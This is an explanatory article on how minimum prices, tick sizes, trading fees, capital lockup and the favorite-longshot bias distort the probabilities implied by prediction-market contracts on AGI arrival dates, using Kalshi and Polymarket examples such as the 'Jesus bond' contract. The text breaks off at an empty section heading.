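# Minimum Prices and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in AGI Date Markets

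## How does a row of contracts imply a distribution of AGI dates?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election result or a product launch. The two biggest, Kalshi and Polymarket, have both offered contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Information, a technology news outlet, describes as an AI system as smart as a person. Each contract has a deadline, and a row of contracts with successive deadlines amounts to a forecast, with some chance of AGI by the end of one year, a larger chance by the end of the next, and the remaining probability assigned to later dates.

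The middle of such a forecast comes from contracts that cost tens of cents. The ends, meaning AGI very soon or very late, often come from contracts that cost a few cents. Prices that low are a poor measure of small probabilities because exchanges reject orders below some minimum price, traders may wait years for their money, and bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias. How far these effects could move an AGI date depends on how prices are converted into probabilities.

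### Reading a price as a probability

A binary contract pays either $1 or nothing, depending on whether a stated event happens. The YES side pays if it happens, and the NO side pays if it doesn't. Someone who owns one of each collects exactly $1 either way, so the two prices should add up to about $1. If YES costs 30 cents, NO costs around 70, and selling YES at 30 is the same bet as buying NO at 70.

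Traders set these prices through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will take. If the bid is 28 cents and the ask is 32, the midpoint is 30. A maker posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it, and that person is the taker. To trade immediately, a taker in this example buys at 32 cents or sells at 28, which is 2 cents worse than the midpoint either way.

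For a 30-cent contract it hardly matters which of these numbers goes into a forecast. It matters a good deal for a cheap one. If the bid is 1 cent and the ask is 3, the probability is 1%, 2% or 3% depending on the choice, and the highest figure is three times the lowest. (Prices also move in fixed steps, called ticks, so there may be no room for an order in between.)

The argument for treating a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance rests on expected value. The YES side pays $1 if the event happens, so if the event has probability p, it is worth p dollars on average. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain by buying at 30 cents, and one who puts it at 20% expects to gain by selling. Their orders move the price until buying and selling balance. In a notice on prediction markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2026), the US regulator of these exchanges, similarly described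 contract prices as reflecting the aggregate beliefs of the participants.

The economist Charles Manski has cautioned that a price need not equal the traders' average belief, because it also depends on how much money traders bet on each belief. In his 2006 model, where traders stake equal budgets, a price of 10 cents could reflect an average belief anywhere from 1% to 19%.

### From several prices to a distribution

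One contract gives one probability. A cumulative ladder is a set of binary contracts on the same event with successive deadlines, and each contract in it is a rung. Take an invented ladder on AGI with three rungs:

| Rung | YES price | NO price | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 6¢ | 94¢ | 6% before 2028 |
| Before 2033 | 60¢ | 40¢ | 54% from 2028 to 2032 |
| Before 2040 | 92¢ | 8¢ | 32% from 2033 to 2039 |
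| No rung | – | – | 8% in 2040 or later, or never |

Each YES price is the chance that AGI comes by that deadline. The chance that it comes between two neighboring deadlines is the difference between their prices, so prices of 6 and 60 cents give 54% for the years 2028 to 2032. The chance left after the last deadline is $1 minus the last price, or 8%, which includes the chance that AGI never comes. In symbols, if the YES prices in dollars are P₁, P₂, up to Pₙ, the implied distribution assigns P₁ to the first interval, Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁ to each later interval, and 1 − Pₙ to the time after the last deadline.

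The subtraction corresponds to a bet that a trader could place. A trader who buys YES on "before 2040" for 92 cents and NO on "before 2033" for 40 cents pays $1.32 in total. If AGI arrives from 2033 through 2039, both contracts pay and the trader collects $2. If it arrives earlier or later, only one pays and the trader collects $1. The trader is therefore certain to get $1 back, and the other 32 cents buys an extra dollar if AGI arrives in that interval.

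This pair of trades also explains why contracts with later dates shouldn't be cheaper than those with earlier dates. If YES on "before 2040" fell to 55 cents while "before 2033" stayed at 60, the pair would cost 95 cents and pay at least $1 in every case. Traders would buy it until the gap closed or the remaining profit no longer covered their costs.

Differencing is somewhat noisy, though. If the bid and ask on each of two rungs are 4 cents apart, each midpoint could be 2 cents off, and the 32% for 2033 to 2039 could be anything from 28% to 36%. The ladder also doesn't show how the probability is spread within those seven years, so anyone who wants a smooth curve or a single median date has to assume a shape between the rungs.

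The effect of a pricing error on the distribution also depends on which contract is mispriced. If the middle contract, for AGI before 2033, is 3 cents too expensive, 3 percentage points of probability move from 2033–2039 to 2028–2033, and the chances of AGI before 2028 or after 2039 don't change. An error on the first contract changes the probability of AGI before 2028, and an error on the last changes the probability of AGI after 2039.

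The early tail is the probability on the earliest dates, and it is priced by a cheap YES contract, which costs 6 cents in the invented ladder. The late tail is the probability on dates after the last rung, and it is priced by a NO contract on that rung, which costs 8 cents when YES costs 92. Since both tails are priced by cheap contracts, anything that inflates the prices of cheap contracts in general can inflate both tails at once.

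Suppose that without distortion, YES on the first rung would trade at 3 cents and NO on the last rung at 5. The distribution would then put 8% outside the years 2028 to 2039. If the distortion adds 3 cents to each of these contracts, their prices become those in the table, and the probability outside those years rises to 14%, though no trader has changed their mind about AGI. A reader of the ladder would infer a higher chance both of AGI arriving next year and of a very long wait.

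NO on the last rung is cheap only if the ladder runs far enough into the future. If YES on that rung trades at 50 cents, the late tail is half of the distribution, and NO also costs about 50 cents. A bias confined to cheap contracts would then have little effect on the late tail.

### Ladders made of ranges

Exchanges can also sell the intervals directly as a bucket ladder, a set of contracts on mutually exclusive ranges, exactly one of which will pay. For AGI, the buckets might be "before 2028", "2028 to 2032" and so on. Each YES price would be the probability of its range, with no subtraction needed.

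Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a real example, though it covers the AI company's value when its shares first trade publicly instead of a date. In November 2026 the page listed seven ranges, from under $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion and above. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7, so the midpoint between the buying and selling prices of YES was 65.5 cents, which matches the 65.5% on Polymarket's chart.

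A forecaster can check the prices in a bucket ladder by adding up the probabilities, which should total 100% because only one bucket can pay. The seven YES prices at which a taker could buy add up to $1.115, and the excess over $1 is called the overround. The seven midpoints add up to about 99 cents, so a forecaster who used the buying prices as probabilities would get a total about 12 points higher than one who used midpoints.

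Cheap contracts are also more common in bucket ladders. Five of Polymarket's seven ranges had midpoints below 10 cents, and two of them were below half a cent. In a cumulative ladder, YES prices rise from rung to rung, so the cheap contracts sit at the two ends. In a bucket ladder, any narrow range can be cheap, including one near the middle, and whatever inflates the prices of cheap contracts inflates each such range separately. The ladders on AGI dates are cumulative, so distorted prices are most likely in the tails.

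### What the AGI contracts pay on

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI dates from January 2024 and is listed in the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contracts, reproduces the rules in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The contract pays YES if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source for verifying the outcome. The rules contain no definition of AGI. The three deadlines are at the start of 2027, 2028 and 2030, so subtracting the 2028 probability from the 2030 one gives a single probability for 2028 and 2029 combined.

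Kalshi's other ladder covers any company, and its rungs include deadlines at the start of 2029, 2030 and 2031. Its rules are much stricter about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must state explicitly that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" don't count, and neither does a statement made before Kalshi issued the contract. The rules are less strict about what counts as a company. A private firm qualifies if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile. A fairly small startup could qualify, so YES contracts could pay out on a claim that most AI researchers wouldn't take seriously. Kalshi can verify the outcome through the company, US securities filings or any of 19 news organizations.

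Those rules also bar anyone who has material non-public information about the outcome from trading. If people obey, the price does not reflect the knowledge of insiders, who would be the first to know about a planned announcement. It is unclear whether they do, since The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information.

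Polymarket's contract, like Kalshi's first ladder, concerns OpenAI alone. An article in The Information treats the two exchanges' contracts as comparable bets on whether OpenAI will announce within the following calendar year that it has developed AGI. A contract with a single deadline gives one point on the distribution, the probability that the event happens by that date, but doesn't show how the probability is spread before or after it. The article also mentions a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, about whether AGI will arise before or after 2036. This market concerns AGI's arrival rather than an announcement by OpenAI, so its probability could differ from those of the other contracts even if every trader held the same views on the technology.

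All three real-money products pay out on an announcement of AGI. A company might announce AGI early because the label attracts customers, or might build it without announcing it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave any AGI declaration by OpenAI legal and financial consequences. The programmer Simon Willison documents that the agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights until AGI, and that a later version required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration.

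In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the briefing in which a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use freely. If he is right, OpenAI can announce AGI more easily now than when Kalshi's contract on the company first appeared, and part of a fat early tail could reflect a sound estimate of the chance of an early marketing announcement rather than mispricing.

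Reporters who covered the launch disagreed about what OpenAI had said. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took it as a claim that the model is AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, presented it as a suggestion that AGI might have arrived. Brockman said it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which contains none of the four verbs in the any-company rules. The rule for the OpenAI ladder is harder to apply because it doesn't list which wordings qualify or fail. Traders in that ladder have to estimate what OpenAI will say and how the exchange will interpret it.

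Kalshi's terms for a similar dated contract let the exchange review the outcome at its sole discretion before paying anyone. They also move the expiration to an earlier date once the event has occurred. If the AGI ladders follow the same terms, the exchange would pay YES holders on every remaining rung almost immediately after accepting an announcement of AGI, while NO holders have to wait until the deadline to collect.

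## How low can a contract's price go?

Exchanges accept orders only at certain prices. With a tick, or price step, of 1 cent, a trader can offer 3 or 4 cents for a contract but not 3.5. The price floor is the lowest price the exchange accepts, usually one tick. The matching ceiling is one tick below $1, because buying YES at 1 cent is the same bet as selling NO at 99. In an AGI ladder, the floor on YES limits how small the early tail can look, and the ceiling does the same for the late tail.

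### When the probability is below one tick

Suppose an AGI contract has a one-cent tick and everyone who follows it puts the probability at 0.2%. A YES contract is then worth 0.2 cents. Nobody wants to pay 1 cent for it, and the exchange rejects lower prices, so there are no bids. Traders are willing to sell at 1 cent, because that is in effect paying 99 cents for a NO contract worth 99.8 cents, an expected gain of 0.8 cents before costs. Sellers would normally undercut each other until that gain disappeared, but they can't go below 1 cent, so they wait in line at that price. The order book then contains only asks at 1 cent.

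The probability a visitor sees then depends on which price the site displays. A site that uses the ask shows 1%, and one that uses the midpoint shows 0.5% if it counts the missing bid as zero. A site that uses the last trade still shows 3% if someone paid 3 cents two months ago and nobody has traded since. It may show 3% for a long time because nobody is bidding.

Some exchanges mix these conventions. Xmarket, a smaller prediction market, displays the midpoint unless the bid and ask are more than 10 cents apart, in which case it displays the last trade. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* equates a 70-cent price with a 70% chance without specifying which price, and Kalshi's *Price Graph* cautions that the percentages on its charts are not absolute probabilities. For a cheap contract, recording the bid and ask is safer than recording the displayed percentage.

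A 0.2% event displayed at 1% looks five times as likely as it is, but the error is only 0.8 percentage points. If the tick is t and the true probability p is smaller than t, an ask at the floor is too high by t − p, which is less than one tick, but the ratio t/p has no upper limit. For an event with a 0.01% chance, a 1-cent ask is 100 times too high, yet the error is only 0.99 points.

How much a minimum price matters depends on the question. A forecaster who wants the chance of AGI by the end of next year can tolerate an error of less than a percentage point. Someone who wants to know whether that chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 learns almost nothing from a lone ask at 1 cent. Kalshi's guide to reading prices gives an extreme case. After an event has effectively happened but before the exchange settles the contract, YES may trade at up to 99 cents while NO falls toward 1 cent, even though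 the real chance of NO is about zero.

Ticks also cause some rounding just above the floor. If traders agree that an event has a 1.4% chance and the tick is 1 cent, buyers will pay 1 cent and sellers will accept 2. The midpoint of 1.5 cents is nearly right, but the ask is 0.6 points too high.

### What the exchanges allow

Kalshi started with one pricing rule for all its contracts. In its *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Notification* (2022) for a contract on hurricane strength, Kalshi set a one-cent tick and limited prices to between 1 and 99 cents. It described the contract as operating similarly to its other binary contracts. In a later, undated notice, Kalshi told software developers that the tick was still one cent on all markets, but that it would introduce smaller ticks to price events more accurately when their likelihood is close to 0% or 100%.

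Kalshi had introduced the smaller steps by April 2026. Its *Fixed-Point Migration* lists three price grids. One has one-cent steps throughout, another has 0.1-cent steps throughout, and the third has 0.1-cent steps below 10 cents and above 90, with one-cent steps in between. In documentation updated on November 25, 2026, Kalshi describes more grids, which it assigns market by market. Most of those with finer steps near the ends also switch step size at 10 and 90 cents. The finest steps are 0.01 cents, used below 1 cent and above 99 for combination contracts, which bundle several events into one bet.

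Polymarket has changed the tick size while a contract was trading. According to *Market Channel*, its page for developers who receive live prices, Polymarket announces a new tick size when the price rises above 96 cents or falls below 4 cents. The page's example is a change from 1 cent to 0.1 cents. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, reports that this statement was in the documentation in June 2025 but was gone by September 2026.

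Dubach also checked the rule against about 1.55 million switches from a 1-cent to a 0.1-cent tick between April and August 2026, counting YES and NO separately. In 92.8% of them, the last midpoint in the preceding hour was below 4 cents or above 96. Most of the exceptions came shortly before the contract closed, and Dubach suspects they followed the same rule but his one-hour window missed the extreme quote. The exchange was applying something very close to the 4-and-96-cent rule as recently as August, whatever its documentation now contains.

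Polymarket can also set a tick by hand, as it did on July 2, 2026, when it moved its main World Cup contracts to 0.25 cents regardless of their prices. Polymarket's *Place Orders* lists six possible ticks, from 10 cents down to 0.01 cents, and the exchange rejects any order whose price doesn't fit the contract's current tick.

| Exchange and date | Tick for cheap contracts | Tick in the middle of the range |
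|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, June 2022 | 1¢ | 1¢ |
| Kalshi, April 2026 | 1¢ or 0.1¢, depending on the contract | 1¢ or 0.1¢ |
| Kalshi, November 2026 | From 1¢ down to 0.01¢, depending on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Polymarket, April to August 2026 | Usually 0.1¢ below 4¢ | Usually 1¢ |

The effect of a tick depends on its size relative to the payout. CME, a group of US futures exchanges, sells event contracts on stock indexes, currencies and commodities. These contracts used to pay $100 and have a tick of $1. CME's *Amendments to the Contract Size and Minimum Price Increments* (2025) cut the payout to $1 and the tick to 1 cent, effective December 7, 2025. Because both fell by a factor of 100, the tick is still 1% of the payout, and the smallest probability above zero that a price can express is still 1%.

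### Which grid applies to AGI contracts

Kalshi's OpenAI contract predates the exchange's price steps of less than 1 cent, so its minimum price was originally 1 cent. Kalshi's current documentation describes the sets of allowed prices but doesn't list which contracts use each set. A forecaster has to look up each AGI contract in Kalshi's market data, where the "price_ranges" field gives the valid prices.

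A quoted price can sometimes reveal a contract's grid. A quote of 2.3 cents can only come from a contract with a finer grid, but a quote of 2 cents could come from any contract, since whole-cent prices are valid on every Kalshi grid. Older data can also mislead, because Kalshi's original price fields hold only whole cents. A chart built from those fields could make a contract with fine steps look as if it had coarse ones.

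On Polymarket, the tick for an AGI contract should depend mainly on its price. Dubach notes that every contract starts with a one-cent tick. A contract that has always traded at 6 cents would normally still have that tick, while one that has fallen to 3 cents would normally have switched to a tick of 0.1 cents. Anyone can check a contract's current tick with Polymarket's *Get tick size* data request.

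But Dubach's evidence for the switch comes mostly from contracts unlike those on AGI. About three-quarters of the switches that fit the rule were in sports markets, and the typical one came two hours before the market's closing time. Only 13.4% happened within 1 cent of the 4- or 96-cent threshold. An AGI contract might drift from 5 cents to 3 over several months, and the data contain few cases like that.

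### Do finer ticks produce better prices?

A smaller tick lets traders quote closer to their true estimates, but they may not do so. Stock index options provide some evidence on what traders do. Their payoff depends on where an index ends up, and the cheapest ones resemble longshots in that they usually expire worthless.

CME already used finer ticks for cheaper options. Its schedule for options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had two ticks, and CME (2023) raised the price at which the larger one took over from 5 index points to 10. In early 2026 it replaced the two ticks with four, giving cheap options narrower steps. CME Group then compared the gap between bid and ask in one week of August 2025 with the same gap a year later. For options expiring the same day, it found:

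| Option price, in index points | Average gap, August 2025 | Average gap, August 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 12.5% |
| 5 to 20 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| 20 to 100 | 2.36 | 0.78 | 67% |

The cheapest options improved least, by a hundredth of a point. CME credits the new ticks for the whole pattern, but the comparison has no control group, and trading volume and volatility could have changed during the year. CME designed the schedule to give finer steps to cheap options and wider ones to expensive options, so the 67% narrowing at the expensive end probably has some other cause. If that cause also affected cheap options, the ticks explain less than 12.5%.

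Polymarket's World Cup change is more relevant here because it involved binary contracts. Dubach followed 40 contracts whose tick went from 1 cent to 0.25 cents. Their typical gap between bid and ask fell by about 64%, compared with 42% for 363 other sports contracts that kept the one-cent tick, which suggests that the old tick had kept the gap wider than it would otherwise have been. But the 40 contracts covered only six games, and Dubach's estimate of the effect using a different statistical method was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of contracts traders offered to buy at the best bid also fell by about 63%, as expected when they can spread their orders over four times as many prices.

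These contracts were on live games, where many people trade and the one-cent tick often kept the bid and the ask from getting any closer. The tick may matter less for cheap contracts. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the half-spread, the distance from the midpoint to the bid or the ask, across Polymarket. In the tenth of contracts with the lowest probabilities, it was 650 to 900 basis points (hundredths of a percent), roughly ten times as wide as for US stocks. He attributes this more to a shortage of people willing to post offers than to bettors' fondness for longshots. If he is right, a smaller tick will do little to narrow the spread on many cheap contracts.

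### Do contracts still seldom trade below a few cents?

A one-cent minimum price is no longer a general rule in prediction markets. The cheapest ranges in Polymarket's ladder on Anthropic's valuation are counterexamples, and so is a contract on whether Bitcoin would reach $150,000 in March 2026. PolyNode, a company that sells Polymarket data, includes a sample order book for the Bitcoin contract in its documentation. The book has bids for about 8.6 million YES contracts at 0.1 cents each, or roughly $8,600 in total, and further bids at 0.2 cents.

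Low quotes are more common than low trades, however. In Dubach's data, when Polymarket switched a cheap contract to the finer tick, the median midpoint was 0.5 cents, which is what an ask at 1 cent with no bid produces. About three-quarters of the switches that fit the rule, at either end of the price range, came from such one-sided books, and about half had no recorded trade beforehand. Many of the cheap contracts were therefore on offer for a cent without anyone buying.

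The claim is more accurate for Kalshi contracts that still have one-cent ticks, since those cannot trade below 1 cent. But the floor can explain only a price of 1 cent, not a price of 3 or 4. In the invented AGI ladder, where a distortion raises the first rung from 3 cents to 6, the floor contributes nothing because both prices are well above it. The floor can add at most just under 1 percentage point to either tail with a one-cent tick, and just under 0.1 points with a 0.1-cent tick.

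Suppose an AGI contract with a 0.1-cent tick trades at 3 cents while well-informed traders put the chance at 1%. The exchange would accept offers to sell for as little as 1.1 cents, so the price stays at 3 cents because either too few people make lower offers or enough buyers are willing to pay 3 cents to absorb them. Sellers may have good reason to hold back, since a trader who sells at 3 cents puts up 97 cents to gain at most 3, pays fees, and may wait years for the money.

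## What does it cost to bet against an unlikely event?

Suppose an AGI contract trades at 3 cents, but well-informed traders put the chance at 1%. A trader who sells YES at that price in effect pays 97 cents for a NO contract worth 99 cents on average, an expected gain of about 2%. If AGI arrives by the contract's date, the trader loses the 97 cents, more than 32 times the largest possible gain of 3 cents.

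Betting against an unlikely event returns less as the price of YES falls. Selling YES at 1 cent means paying 99 cents for NO to gain at most 1 cent, a return of about 1% even if the event is impossible. On a contract with 0.1-cent ticks, a trader could sell YES at 0.1 cents, but would put up 99.9 cents to gain at most 0.1 cents. Finer ticks let the price fall further, but traders have little reason to sell at those lower prices. Any fees reduce these small gains, and so does any interest the trader gives up while waiting for the contract to resolve.

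### Trading fees

Kalshi charges takers a fee that depends on the price:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent

Here C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. The fee is the same at 1 cent as at 99 cents, so it doesn't matter which side the taker is on. For one contract at 1 cent, the formula gives about 0.07 cents, which rounds up to 1 cent. That is the most the seller could gain, so the seller can't make a profit. For 100 contracts at the same price, the formula gives 6.93 cents, which rounds up to 7 cents, or 7% of the seller's maximum gain of $1.

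The 7% rate still applies. 0xinsider's *Kalshi Fees Explained* quotes amounts from the February 5, 2026 schedule, and these match the formula, as does a worked example in Kalshi's current *Fee Rounding* documentation. Kalshi now rounds the customer's balance instead of the fee, and refunds excess rounding when an order fills in several pieces. Most customers have balances in whole cents, so one NO contract at 99 cents still costs them $1 in total.

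Makers pay less than takers on Kalshi. Where Kalshi charges a maker fee, the formula uses 0.0175 in place of 0.07, according to the gambling news site InGame. This fee replaced a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which was a quarter of the price of a 1-cent contract. The broker Robinhood still charges a flat 2 cents per contract, according to InGame (2026), so a NO contract priced at 99 cents costs $1.01 and pays at most $1. Polymarket's taker fee has the same form as Kalshi's. PolySimulator's *Trading Fees*, which reproduces Polymarket's fee schedule, lists a rate of 4% for technology markets.

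For large orders, the fees from these formulas do little to keep prices up. A Kalshi taker who puts the chance at 1% expects to profit by selling at any price above about 1.07 cents, so the fee accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of a 1% AGI probability.

Fees mattered more on PredictIt, an older US exchange that features in much of the early evidence on cheap contracts. Prediction Hunt, a site that compares prediction markets, lists fees of 10% on profits and 5% on withdrawals. Suppose someone deposits 97 cents, buys NO and wins. The profit fee takes 0.3 cents of the 3-cent gain, and the withdrawal fee takes 5% of the remaining 99.7 cents. The winner is left with 94.7 cents, 2.3 cents less than they deposited. A customer who makes one such bet and withdraws loses money whenever YES is priced below about 5.5 cents, even if the event is impossible. Regular customers could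 spread the withdrawal fee over many bets.

Even those fees can't explain the oddest PredictIt prices. Eric Neyman recalls in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) that Donald Trump's chance of becoming president was about 16% on PredictIt after he had lost the 2020 election.

### Why longshot buyers lose more to fees

Fees can produce a favorite-longshot bias even if traders don't overestimate small probabilities on average. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan (2023) models risk-averse traders betting on an event with true probability π. Their beliefs are spread symmetrically around π, and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Without fees, the price equals π and both sides break even.

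Whelan then adds a flat fee F on each side of every contract. Someone whose belief is within F of the price no longer expects to profit from either side, so the people with the most accurate beliefs stop trading. The price usually stays close to π, because the fee drives away optimists and pessimists in similar numbers. Each side then loses about F per contract on average, but the longshot buyer has invested much less money. The share of the investment lost is approximately:

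- F / (π + F) for the YES buyer
- F / (1 − π + F) for the NO buyer

If a contract on a 2% event trades at 2 cents and the fee is 1 cent, the YES buyer loses about 33% on average and the NO buyer about 1%. At very low prices, this overstates the YES buyer's loss. A flat fee makes cheap contracts riskier relative to their cost, which reduces demand and pushes their price below the event's true probability. In Whelan's numerical solution, the cheapest contracts trade about 15% below their true probability, and buyers lose about 25% after fees.

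Kalshi's fee formula raises about as much revenue overall but has a much weaker effect. The cheapest contracts trade only about 3% below their true probability, and their buyers lose about 3.5%, slightly less than buyers of contracts on events with a 25% chance. So most of the extra loss on longshots disappears when the fee shrinks with the price.

In both cases the price of a longshot is slightly too low, even though its buyers lose money. A forecaster who lowered the implied probability of an early AGI date because of those losses would be adjusting it in the wrong direction. Whelan found one fee structure that makes cheap contracts too expensive, a version of Kalshi's formula in which only winners pay, but the effect was also just a few percent of the probability, or less than a tenth of a percentage point for a 2% event.

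### Money that is tied up for years

Waiting can have a much larger effect. The discount factor, d, is the value today of $1 paid when the contract resolves. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 paid in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴ dollars today, or about 85.5 cents, so d is about 0.855.

Let q be the probability of the event, and suppose everyone agrees on q and d. A YES contract is worth qd today, so nobody pays more than that for it. Someone who sells YES at price P puts up 1 − P dollars and gets a NO contract worth (1 − q)d. The sale makes sense only if 1 − P is at most (1 − q)d, so the lowest price a seller accepts is 1 − (1 − q)d. The gap between the two limits is

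[1 − (1 − q)d] − qd = 1 − d

The probability cancels out, so the gap is the same for a 2% event and a 50% one. One YES and one NO contract are together worth d today, since exactly one will pay $1 at the end. But the exchange collects $1 from the two traders at the start, so one or both must bear the loss of 1 − d.

For an event with a 2% chance, the limits are:

| Wait | Return given up per year | Most a buyer pays | Least a seller accepts | Gap |
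|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 1.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 3.8¢ |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 2.0¢ | 2.5¢ | 0.5¢ |
| 4 years | 4% | 1.7¢ | 16.2¢ | 14.5¢ |
| 4 years | 0.5% | 2.0¢ | 3.9¢ | 2.0¢ |

A NO holder on the 2031 rung of Kalshi's any-company ladder would have to wait about four years. YES holders would probably collect earlier if a company announced AGI before the deadline. Collecting earlier could raise the highest price a buyer would pay from 1.7 cents to at most 2 cents, but the seller's limit would stay at 16.2 cents.

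Discounting allows a 2% event to trade at 16 cents, but it doesn't by itself raise the price that high. If everybody put the chance at 2%, nobody would pay more than 1.7 cents and nobody would sell for less than 16.2, so there would be no trades. For the contract to trade at 10 cents, some buyers must think the event more likely or want the contract for another reason. The long wait then keeps better-informed traders from selling to them.

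The displayed probability could be too high even without such buyers. If the bid is 1.7 cents and the ask is 16.2 cents, the midpoint is about 9 cents, so a site that displays midpoints would show about 9% even if every trader thought the probability was 2%.

If traders disagree, delay can also raise the price itself. Whelan cites a 2013 model by the economists Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, in which traders don't mind risk but discount delayed payments. Events with less than a 50% chance end up overpriced in that model, the opposite of what Whelan finds for a flat fee. Intuitively, the seller of a cheap contract puts up most of the dollar and so bears most of the cost of waiting.

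### Interest on open positions

An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest while traders wait. Kalshi currently pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, including their collateral. When it introduced the interest, at 4.05%, it told customers that positions in any market would earn it, so AGI contracts should qualify. A trader who could get 4% elsewhere gives up only about 0.5% a year, and the four-year gap shrinks from 14.5 cents to about 2 cents.

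Some traders give up more than that. Kalshi pays interest only to eligible US customers whose average monthly balance, including positions, is at least $250. It can also change the rate at any time, so someone who bets on a 2031 deadline doesn't know what the position will earn in 2029. A trader who expects to earn 10% a year from other bets, rather than 4%, gives up about 6.5% a year even after Kalshi's interest, which makes the four-year gap about 22 cents.

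Polymarket pays a 4% annual reward on positions, but only in markets that it selects. In March 2026, Polymarket's *What are we doing?* listed 13 eligible events, all political, including the 2028 US presidential election and the possible departures of several national leaders. None concerned AGI. Polymarket's current documentation still limits the reward to eligible markets, so a forecaster should check whether an AGI contract has since been added. If it hasn't, a contract with a year left has a gap of nearly 4 cents. A low-priced AGI contract could therefore cost more on Polymarket than on Kalshi even if traders on both exchanges had the same beliefs.

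### The contract on the return of Jesus Christ

One Polymarket contract comes close to isolating the cost of waiting. It pays YES holders if the Second Coming of Jesus Christ occurs by December 31, 2026, and a similar contract covered 2025. If most traders put the chance at practically zero, nearly all of the YES price is distortion. According to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know*, some traders call the contract the "Jesus bond" because betting against it resembles lending money to the US government.

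With q at zero, the lowest price a seller accepts is simply 1 − d. Competition among sellers should keep the price at or below that limit, which shrinks as the deadline approaches. Using a 4% return, the limit can be compared with actual prices in 2026:

| Date | YES price | Days left | Seller's limit at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around February 10 | 4.7¢ | about 325 | 3.4¢ |
| February 19 | 4¢ | 315 | 3.3¢ |
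| Mid-March | 4¢ | 290 | 3.1¢ |
| June 12 | 2¢ | 202 | 2.1¢ |

The June price, from CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026), fits the limit, but the earlier prices are too high. According to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026), the price jumped to 4.7 cents because of a second contract, on whether the first would rise above 5% by February 17. Holders of YES on the second contract could profit by buying YES on the first and driving up its price. But the price was still 4 cents two days after that deadline, according to Edelstein's *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (2026), and in mid-March, according to Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026). The second contract doesn't easily explain those later prices.

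Buying NO at 96 cents in mid-March gave an annualized return of about 5.3%. People who bought in April 2025 earned a similar annualized return of 5.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), as cited by Gizmodo. A 4% discount rate accounts for about three-quarters of the 4-cent gain on the March purchase. Traders may have wanted the rest as compensation for keeping money on a cryptocurrency exchange.

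Heavy trading did not remove the distortion. Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, puts the volume at over $70 million and the YES price between 1% and 4% for most of the year. An AGI contract at 3 cents on Polymarket, with most of a year left and no holding reward, could therefore reflect a 3% chance or almost no chance.

Neyman calculates that in March 2025, a trader pushing the 2025 contract from 3 cents down to 1 would have had to put up over $1 million until the end of the year to earn about $13,000. That small return explains why nobody did it, but not why anyone was buying. Neyman doubts that the buyers were believers or that many people would spend hundreds of dollars on a joke. He favors the explanation of a friend who trades on Polymarket, that the buyers were betting that other traders would need cash.

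A trader buys YES at 3 cents from someone who puts up 97 cents for NO. Months later, the NO holder spots a better bet on an election and needs the money for it. The NO holder sells for 95 cents, which is equivalent to buying YES at 5 cents. The original buyer sells YES at 5 cents and makes 2 cents, though neither of them ever thought the event might happen.

Neyman's main evidence comes from the 2024 US presidential election. A week before the vote, a Polymarket contract paying $1 if Kamala Harris won Kentucky, a safe Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. On election day the price was around 1.5 cents, because traders who had bet against her were selling their positions to get cash for other election bets. Her chances, which Neyman puts at 0.1%, had not improved. In June, a contract on a Democratic win in Kentucky had cost 6.5 cents, though the real chance was about 1%. Neyman estimates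 that betting against it offered a 16% annualized return. The 4% discount rate can therefore be far too low when traders have many other bets to make.

In the comments on Neyman's post, one reader relays a prominent trader's view that the need for cash is only part of the explanation, and that Polymarket's rewards for posting orders also matter. Another reader explains that when the midpoint is below 10 cents, traders must post both bids and asks to earn those rewards. Someone who considers YES worthless may therefore still bid for it. Traders in a cheap AGI contract would have the same incentive if it carries the rewards.

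### Selling before the deadline

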